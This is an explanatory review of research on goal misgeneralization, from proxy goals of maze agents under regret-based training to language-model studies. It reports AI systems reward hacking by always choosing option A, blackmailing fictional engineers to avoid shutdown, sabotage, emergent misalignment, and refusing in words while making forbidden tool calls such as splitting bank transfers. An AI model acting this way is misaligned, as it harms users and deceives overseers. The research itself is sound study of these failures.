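Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average result over the training levels, but in practice it stops within some error ε of the maximum. Results are on a scale from 0 to 1. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the maximum in training and is optimal for the proxy in deployment, but falls more than βC short there under the true goal. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

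Suppose that the cheese is worth 1 whenever the mouse reaches it, that it is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and that training stops within 0.02 of the maximum. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 in training if the cheese is there in 99% of the mazes. This is only 0.01 below the maximum, so training may stop at that score. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes in deployment, the same mouse scores 0.1.

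More precise training helps, but slowly. If training comes within 0.005 of the maximum, the mouse finds the cheese in at least half of the unusual training mazes. It can still ignore the cheese in the other half, and if the unusual mazes in deployment are of the same kind, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Because unusual mazes are 90 times as common in deployment as in training, the average loss can be up to 90 times as large in deployment. To guarantee a deployment loss of at most 0.02, training would have to come within about 0.0002 of the maximum.

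Like the earlier theorems on trained agents, this one gives no probability. Training might also find a mouse that goes for the cheese, since that policy scores even higher, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model the inductive bias that would determine which policy training finds.

### Training against the worst case

Their proposed remedy is to replace the average with the worst case. An adversary, which can be a simple program, looks for the mixture of levels on which the agent has the highest regret, and the agent trains to make that regret as low as possible:

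minimize over policies π: the maximum over level mixtures Λ of regret(π, Λ).

This objective is called minimax expected regret. The adversary would give the mouse that always goes to the corner only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. This would raise the mouse's regret from 0.01 to 1, far above the permitted error of 0.02.

The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible result in deployment. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent with a worst-case regret of at most 0.02 then has a regret of at most 0.02 on every mixture of levels, including the one used in deployment. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy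 within ε of optimal on every possible mixture must be within ε of the best possible worst-case regret.

The comparison slightly favors the second method, because a worst-case error of 0.02 is much harder to achieve than an average error of 0.02. The second method's advantage in practice depends on whether an algorithm can find the worst levels and learn from them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried having the adversary look for levels where the agent scores lowest. For most training mixtures in the corner maze, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents learned little from these levels and did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids such levels, because the agent's regret is zero when nobody can reach the cheese.

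Training against an adversary that picks high-regret mazes can fail when the agent cannot see everything it needs to know. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent cannot see which arm is right, and it earns 1 for the right one and −1 for the wrong one. If both are equally likely, it averages 0, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so its regret is 1 and no training can reduce it. Reaching the goal in an ordinary maze earns 0.9, so regret there is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

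A proxy goal can survive in the same way. A mouse that goes to the corner in every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 there, so the T-mazes remain its worst case and it still satisfies the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to agents with limited information, but the permitted loss grows by the amount by which unavoidable regret in the worst case exceeds unavoidable regret in deployment. If only ordinary mazes occur in deployment, that difference is 1, and the guarantee doesn't rule out any behaviour. Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds. Once the agent's regret on the worst levels can't be reduced further, they fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise there and then minimize the worst-case regret on the remaining levels.

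### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three 13-by-13 maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Distinguishing levels made up 0.001% to 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The main tests used only levels from the generator of distinguishing levels.

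Ordinary training drew its levels at random, a method called domain randomization. The first regret-based method, prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 high-regret levels and trains on them. The second, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could, for example, move walls or the mouse's starting position, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

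Both regret-based methods require the highest possible score on each level. The researchers tried a practical estimate, the best score achieved on that level during training, and an exact value, calculated by solving each maze.

| Training method | Outcome as distinguishing levels became rarer |
|---|---|
| Random levels | Learned the proxy below about 10% in the corner and key games, and below about 1% in the dish game |
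| Level replay, estimated regret | Learned the true goal at 1% in the corner game, but was the least robust regret-based method overall |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | Learned the true goal at 1% in the corner game, but did worse than random levels in the key game |
| ACCEL, exact regret | Remained robust in all three games at every share above zero |
| ACCEL with edits that can create distinguishing levels | Could prevent the failure even at a share of zero |

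Agents that failed were still competent. They did well on ordinary levels. On levels that distinguished the intended goal from the learned one, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried far more keys than they could use.

When agents train on random levels, the share of distinguishing levels they need depends on the details of the game. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, 2% was enough. In the dish game, the researchers deliberately made the dish conspicuous by giving it six layers of the agent's input and the cheese only one. When each had one layer, all the methods produced fairly robust agents even if distinguishing levels were rare. Longer training also helped in some cases. At a share of 0.1%, agents trained on random dish levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make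 them as robust as agents trained with most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The regret-based methods worked by training on rare levels more often. When an adversary came across a maze with the cheese in an unusual place, it would find high regret there and keep the maze for training. The methods therefore failed when such mazes were extremely rare. Level replay can only keep levels that the generator has produced, so when the generator produced no such mazes, neither level replay nor the main version of ACCEL could obtain any. Even when these mazes made up a larger share of the generated levels, some agents still failed at particular cheese positions.

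The key game showed a different weakness. Suppose a level has three chests, the agent has never opened more than one, and it now opens one every time. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the agent could have opened two more. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the adversary underestimated regret on exactly the levels that would have corrected the agent's goal. ACCEL can edit levels more freely, which seems to have made the problem worse. It did well with exact regret, but calculating that meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. Exact regret also depends on the best possible result, which nobody can calculate for most real tasks.

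### Building the missing levels and rewarding them

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the designer can train the agent on distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Both assumptions held in the mazes, where a program could put the cheese anywhere and touching it always earned a point.

The first assumption limits the worst-case guarantee to levels that the generator can produce, though it covers every mixture of them. At the support desk, a generator might vary the customers, the problems and the length of the queue, but if it never includes a tool for deleting tickets, no adversary can find a level that separates reward A from reward B. The company would have to know roughly what kinds of tools the agent might one day have, but it would not have to suspect deletion in particular. It could supply a long list of tools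 and leave the adversary to find which ones caused trouble.

One experiment suggests that training on levels somewhat like the missing ones can help. When the distinguishing mazes in training had the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, regret-based training still sometimes produced mice that found it anywhere in the maze. Agents trained on random levels did poorly whatever the size of the region. It is unclear whether this would extend to a new tool, which differs from the old ones in more than position.

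The second assumption seems harder to meet. Suppose the generator includes the deletion tool, but the company learned reward function B from old tickets. Under B, an agent has a regret of 1 for each ticket it solves but could have deleted. The adversary will select these tickets, and the agent will train on them until it deletes every one. If the tool were available on 1% of tickets, an agent that ignored it would lose only 0.01 points per ticket on average, so ordinary training might well leave the agent solving tickets as the company wanted. Regret-based training makes an agent follow its reward function closely in rare situations, which is an advantage only if the reward function is correct in those situations.

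Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will be better adversaries, since they could find or invent rare situations more effectively. That would help with the first assumption, but a better adversary would exploit a mistake in the reward just as effectively. They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there. Later work in which agents learn several candidate goals in the coin game is based on the same idea.

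## Experiments on language models trained on ambiguous data

Unlike the mouse in a maze, which learns only from its training levels, a language model is pretrained on a great deal of human writing, so it might be able to recognise what a set of fine-tuning examples is meant to teach. Researchers test this in the same way as in the coin and cheese experiments. They train the model on examples that fit two explanations, then test it on examples where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

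The results are harder to interpret than those of the maze experiments because a model's choice can have at least three sources: a learned value, a surface habit or the prompt. A learned value should still guide the choice when the wording, layout and order of the options change. A surface habit follows the layout, whatever the options contain. An effect of the prompt should disappear when the text that causes it is removed.

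### A user's values and a user's tastes

Suppose a user always prefers an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The user may care about avoiding harm or may just like formal language. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed language models 5, 20 or 40 such choices and then swapped the styles, so that one assistant avoided harm but wrote informally, while the other was fair and wrote formally. The models had to predict which one the user would choose.

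The benchmark combines 11 values, such as justice and benevolence, with 20 surface preferences that crowdworkers rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable. When people knew which value a user held, they picked the matching option 91% of the time, so the values were recognisable in the text.

Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, predictions followed the deeper value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Size did not help, as the smaller model did better in three of five pairs from the same family, and the two models in a pair differed by 7 percentage points on average. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Reasoning step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because the models often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. An explicit instruction to follow the deeper value raised the rate to only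 33%. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may perform differently.

The examples were in the prompt and no weights changed, so this is an effect of the prompt. It shows a kind of inductive bias, which is the explanation a model tends to use when both fit. It reveals little about the model's own values, because the model was asked what someone else would choose. The 30% result is not clearly a mistake. Someone who has chosen formal language 40 times may well like formal language, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value is not always the reasonable prediction. The 33% result is more worrying, since the instruction had removed the ambiguity. The models did well when the prompt named the value, so they seem to have had trouble inferring it from the user's choices.

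### The right answer always in the same place

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into four-option questions. They then used reinforcement learning to update models' weights, rewarding them for choosing the correct option. In one version of the training data, the correct option was always A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

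The experiments used ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, trained on 1,266 questions. The test had 135 new questions with the options in random order. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 67% after training on shuffled options and 26% after training with the answer always at A. In the second case, it chose A 99% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 82% and 31%. The larger Qwen models stayed accurate under the same reward, so susceptibility depended on more than size.

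Many of the models could still do the maths. When asked how much more one juice box cost than another, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out $2, which was option D, but answered A. A language model acting as judge found that this model's reasoning supported the correct answer while its choice was wrong in 66% of cases. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this in 19%. The reward did not require the choice to match the reasoning. The first stage of training had also required only a letter as the answer, which may have contributed to the mismatch.

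The habit of choosing A spread beyond maths. On 50 questions from subjects such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to recommend earning money either by killing people or through honest work. It recommended killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and in none when the same text was option B. The difference showed that the model had learned to prefer option A, though someone who had seen only the first version might have concluded that maths training had corrupted its values. This test used a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never recommended killing in either position.

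A further 200 training steps on shuffled questions removed the habit of favouring option A in only some models. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still recommended killing in 70% of samples when that was option A. Tests on the training task can miss a remaining preference like this, because a model's maths score can recover while it still favours A on other subjects.

### Reinforcement learning as a choice between policies

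Models may also begin reinforcement learning already able to behave in several ways, and training may then mostly determine which one they use. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answered science questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused identical questions labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model behaved as each character about half the time.

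The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The result also held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

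To explain this, Barzdukas and colleagues treat the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ, which depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ through wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ). If training raises the average reward as steeply as possible, each score changes at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the maximum die out, however well they would have behaved elsewhere.

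The factor wᵢ also matters when two policies earn the same reward. The more common policy produces more of the model's answers, so training reinforces it more often. Suppose two policies always earn 1 and start with weights of 50% and 30%, while a third earns 0 and starts at 20%. By the time the third has dropped to 1%, the first has risen to 78% and the second has fallen to 21%. In the Bayesian picture from the behavioral selection essay, equal rewards would leave the odds between the first two policies unchanged. If real training works like this mixture, it can strengthen whatever tendency the model started with, even when the data don't favour that tendency.

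Another experiment used years as labels. One policy answered questions labelled 2024 or earlier and refused later ones, and two others did the same with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026. Training on questions labelled 2025 moved the model to the policy with the 2025 cutoff, and further training on questions labelled 2026 moved it to the one with the 2026 cutoff. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Regular retraining on recent tasks may therefore fail to fix a model's behaviour on future ones.

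The researchers trained these policies into the model themselves, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. A label in the prompt triggered the refusals, and training determined which label did so. Swapping labels on identical questions shows that the model could still answer the questions it refused. This test would not distinguish a refusal triggered by the label from one that served some further goal, since both would occur on the same prompts.

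### Predicting which values will spread

Before training a model on one value, developers would like to know which of its other values will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these changes using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 49 of the values, one value at a time, using either preferred and rejected answers or examples of good answers.

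They then tested each trained model on all 66 values in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflicted. The score for each value is the share of the gap to 100% that training closed. If a model followed a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on another value and in 80% afterwards, the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative score means the model followed the value less often after training.

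To predict these scores, the researchers measured how similar each pair of values was. Comparing the values' written descriptions barely helped, with a rank correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual spread. The best methods used the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. One method, which reached a correlation of 0.45, measured how activations differed between answers that respected a value and answers that violated it, then compared these differences for each pair of values.

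A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty might affect kindness more than the reverse. This symmetry limits any similarity measure to a correlation of about 0.89, so most of the remaining error must have other causes. Better examples of each value did not improve the predictions much.

Comparing activations also helped predict whether models stick to their values. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message that contradicted the set into the conversation. Models were more likely to stick to their values when those values had similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with similarity between the values' descriptions was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. Two principles with similar descriptions can therefore have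 very different effects in training. The study trained on clear examples of a single value, so it did not test whether activations can predict which of two tied values a model will adopt.

### How far narrow training reaches

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The training examples fit both a narrow rule about code and a broad disposition to do harm, so the model's answers on other subjects depend on how much of the broad disposition it learns.

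Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that emergent misalignment fades with distance from the training data. They ran each model, before fine-tuning, on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, and used its activations to measure how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training data. After fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further away. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

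This correlation is probably higher than it would be for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the layer of the network that predicted best. The scores came from a language model whose ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. Even so, the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations and across many layers.

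How far the effect spread depended on format as well as subject matter. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. If the models had simply learned to be harmful, the format should have mattered much less.

Distance also helps to separate an effect of training from an effect of the prompt. Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with the original models given a system prompt telling them to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 for the trained versions and −0.08 for the prompted versions. Putting eight harmful answers in the prompt gave a correlation of +0.43. The test is less reliable for small changes to a prompt. Adding a random token to the end could change how harmful the answers were, and distance barely predicted these changes.

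Asking a model who it is can fail to reveal damage from its training. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put this question to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, and its answers looked mostly normal. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, its descriptions of itself became inconsistent. They conclude that such training destabilises a model's usual character rather than replacing it with a coherent evil one. Li and colleagues also reject the idea of a general evil persona, but they explain the effect by distance from the training data.

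Good behaviour can also generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on realistic scenarios and rewarded it for showing beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data.

### Training on reasons as well as actions

If the same actions fit several motives, developers could try telling the model which one they intend. Anthropic tested this after finding that Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 by giving it a goal and an opportunity to reach it through blackmail, sabotage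 or framing someone for a crime.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed that prompt before training. The assistant still resisted in every example, but it more often explained why. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

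| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The advice data provide the best evidence that the model learned more than a surface habit. In these conversations, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The model never had to resist temptation itself, so it could not have learned to refuse one familiar kind of trap. Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. This step could have improved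 more than the reasons in the answers, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of reasons from that of better answers.

Before the usual fine-tuning, the researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited number of scenarios and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

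OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much weaker effect. Midtraining continues a model's pretraining on selected documents before fine-tuning. OpenAI trained versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly, and then on maths, coding and reasoning. The two versions differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. They mostly scored alike on chat tests, though the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did better on one benchmark. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, neither version differed significantly from a model trained without the extra documents.

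OpenAI's documents described what fictional systems did and why, while Anthropic's also explained the character it wanted Claude to have. OpenAI left out later safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic tested whether the effect lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. A model may need to use a stated principle during later training to keep acting on it.

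### When stated principles settle a tie

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made two motives fit the fine-tuning data exactly, which neither company had done. In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One motive is to follow a charter that ranks the crews by rules based on skill and on whose turn it is, and never mentions cost. The other is to hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit.

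Both versions then received the same 8,192 fine-tuning examples, in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter called for a different crew from the cheapest one, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Because the fine-tuning examples were identical, this difference came from the documents.

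A small amount of contrary evidence removed this effect. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive, the first version followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

The new examples had removed the ambiguity, which may also explain the result that Baines and colleagues present as a sign that midtraining is brittle. Choosing the cheapest crew now fit every example given to the first version, while following the charter fit only 98%, so training on the data favoured a switch. Randomising 2% of the levels in Langosco and colleagues' coin game had helped agents learn the intended goal, whereas here the same share of examples taught the model an unintended one. Real training data contain errors, and if some of them consistently favour a rival motive, stated principles may not outweigh them.

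The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another test, the fine-tuning examples openly followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Training on documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the other two rules from 19% to 53%, but raised a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's rate only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with descriptions.

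The training method also changed the outcome. The researchers compared methods on a newer Gemma model that can reason before it answers. Reading about the charter raised the model's rate of following it by 34 percentage points when the model learned from ambiguous examples, but by 8 points when it was trained on the same task with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. In the second case, it usually chose the cheapest crew. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

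Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a simple invented setting, and companies may have better methods than the published ones. The results do show that a model's statements can reveal little about its choices. One version followed the charter 90% of the time and another 13% of the time, but in chat they showed about equal knowledge of its rules and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

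## Experiments that give language models tools

The gap between a model's statements and its choices matters more once the model can act, because it can refuse a request in writing and still carry it out. Several 2026 studies measured this gap by giving models the same harmful requests with and without tools. A tool is a function, such as one that transfers money, that the model calls by writing a structured command for other software to carry out. The model's weights are the same in both conditions, so any change in behaviour comes from its situation.

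### A bank transfer with and without a tool

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on one task in a simulated bank. The bank's policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger payments to avoid the cap. Each model received the same 250 prompts, 50 for each of five kinds of request, in three conditions: as a chatbot without tools, as an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, and as an agent whose forbidden transfers the software blocked. This made 1,500 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

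| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describing an emergency | 12% | 18% |

The corresponding rate in chat was 0%, but only because a chatbot cannot transfer money, so its advice is a fairer comparison. Llama never suggested breaking the policy, while Mistral did so in 2% of the authority prompts and 18% of each of the arithmetic and emergency prompts. In one example, the model refused in chat to move $2,000 because of the cap, then made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool. With the tool, Llama broke the policy even without pressure, and did so far more often on plain requests than in emergencies.

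The effective sample is smaller than 1,500 runs, because each rate in the table combines 100 runs that used the same 50 prompts twice, and the models always chose their most probable output. Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic runs but completed them in 41%, and conclude that blocking hides many unsafe attempts. The completion rate may be half the attempt rate simply because the software blocked violations in half of the runs.

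### Requests that models refuse in chat

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) covered more situations and focused on requests that a model had refused in chat. Its 2,304 prompts were about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style wording. This gave 384 matched sets of harmful requests for each of five models. The tools could, for example, place trades, retrieve patient records or change grades. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, such as by filling in a required approval field with "skip_approval". The program flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

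| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to unsafe calls with tools | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When it had tools, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289 requests, and for about 190 when the prompt also added pressure. Neither model size nor the refusal rate in chat predicted which models would most often make unsafe calls for requests they had refused in chat. Command R's figure is low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

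A refusal in chat still partly predicted what the model would do. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls for about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, compared with 23% of those it had refused. For Qwen, the rates were closer, at about 62% and 52%.

Gupta and colleagues named particular tools in their prompts for the tool conditions but not in their chat prompts. Because the wording changed along with what the model could do, they did not isolate the effect of having tools.

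### How much of the change comes from seeing the tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, made the change in steps. They point out that Yu and colleagues had no condition in which the model was shown tools but told to reply in words. To add one, they took requests from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks for agents, and changed only the surrounding instructions and tools.

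Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in ordinary chat and 96% when a system prompt encouraged it to use tools but none were available. When the tools were shown, its refusal rate fell to 40%, even though it was told to answer in prose. Explicitly telling it to call the tool lowered the rate to 10%. Across eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Showing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of that drop, or 23% to 62% when the researchers removed from the system prompt a conflicting instruction to make tool calls.

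Part of the drop could come from a difference in measurement. In chat, a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, while in the conditions with tools the researchers looked for calls to particular functions.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that training left the scope of the rule ambiguous. In chat, "never write harmful text" and "never help with harm" lead to the same answers, so examples from chat fit both. With a tool, the two rules can lead to different actions, as they did with the deletion tool at the support desk. If a model has learned the first rule, it should refuse in words while still making the harmful tool call, and more refusal training in chat should not make its calls safer. Safety training that includes tools should close the gap between what the model says and what it does.

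The other explanation is that the model holds the same value in both settings but applies it less reliably when it chooses actions. If so, it should recognise harm in both settings and still refuse the worst requests when it has tools. More refusal training in chat should make its actions safer, and restoring whatever signal has weakened should bring back the refusals.

Some models behave as if they had learned a rule that covers what they write but not which tools they call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs. In some runs, the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool. Those runs still included 219 cases in which a model made a forbidden call and refused in its final answer. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy,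 2026), seven small open models called a web-retrieval tool for harmful requests, and 33.6% of those calls were accompanied by a written refusal. The same combination could also occur if a model had learned rules about both words and actions, but the rule about actions was too weak to stop the call.

The training results are evidence against the idea that the models learned a rule that applies only to words. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. No example contained a tool call. After training, harmful calls fell from 70% to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes 3, and from 90% to 28% in Mistral Nemo 12B, while these models still made about 95% or more of the harmless calls. The evidence is preliminary because each model was trained only once, and results for the other four models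 were inconclusive because the training also disrupted their harmless tool use. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on conversations in which Claude only gave ethical advice greatly reduced its misconduct in tests with tools.

Kutasov and colleagues also found some support for the idea that tools were missing from training. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat environments used for safety training. The tools were no use for answering the users' requests, and the users' messages stayed the same, but the model's behaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing improved faster. The gain was small, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the system prompts.

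In Gupta and colleagues' study, replacing a neutral system prompt with one that stated explicit safety constraints lowered the rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen. This result fits either explanation, since the constraints might strengthen a value that the model was applying weakly or make clear that the rule also covers tool calls.

Models' internal activations provide more direct evidence. Rodríguez and colleagues found that a measure of harmfulness fitted to activations in chat still worked when models had tools. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked the harmful one higher 76% to 91% of the time. This shows that tools do not simply stop models from recognising harm, but it does not separate the two explanations, because a rule about words would also require models to recognise harm. The requests that models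 still refuse are a better test. In chat they refused nearly everything harmful, but with tools they mostly refused only the requests that their activations indicated were more harmful. The second explanation predicts this pattern, whereas a rule about words would not lead a model to refuse any tool call.

### Restoring the refusal signal

If chat and action share a signal that tools only weaken, restoring that signal should reverse most unsafe tool calls. To test this, Gupta and colleagues averaged each model's activations on harmful chat prompts and subtracted the average on harmless ones. They scaled the difference to length 1 and called the resulting vector, r, the refusal direction. The strength of the signal is h · r, where h is the model's internal state when it begins to respond. The signal was significantly weaker with tools in every model except Llama, and in all five models a weaker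 signal predicted an unsafe call.

They then set the signal back to its strength c on the matching chat prompt:

h′ = h + (c − h · r) r.

In a separate test, they removed the signal in chat to see whether refusals depended on it.

| Model | Chat refusals before and after removing the signal | Unsafe calls reversed by restoring it | Of all unsafe calls, share replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|
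| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 90% | 3% |

Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five models. In most reversals, the model made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls that remained were still unsafe. Gemma was the exception, but it had made only about 39 unsafe calls to begin with. Making the signal stronger than in chat did not solve the problem either, since in Mistral and Llama the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

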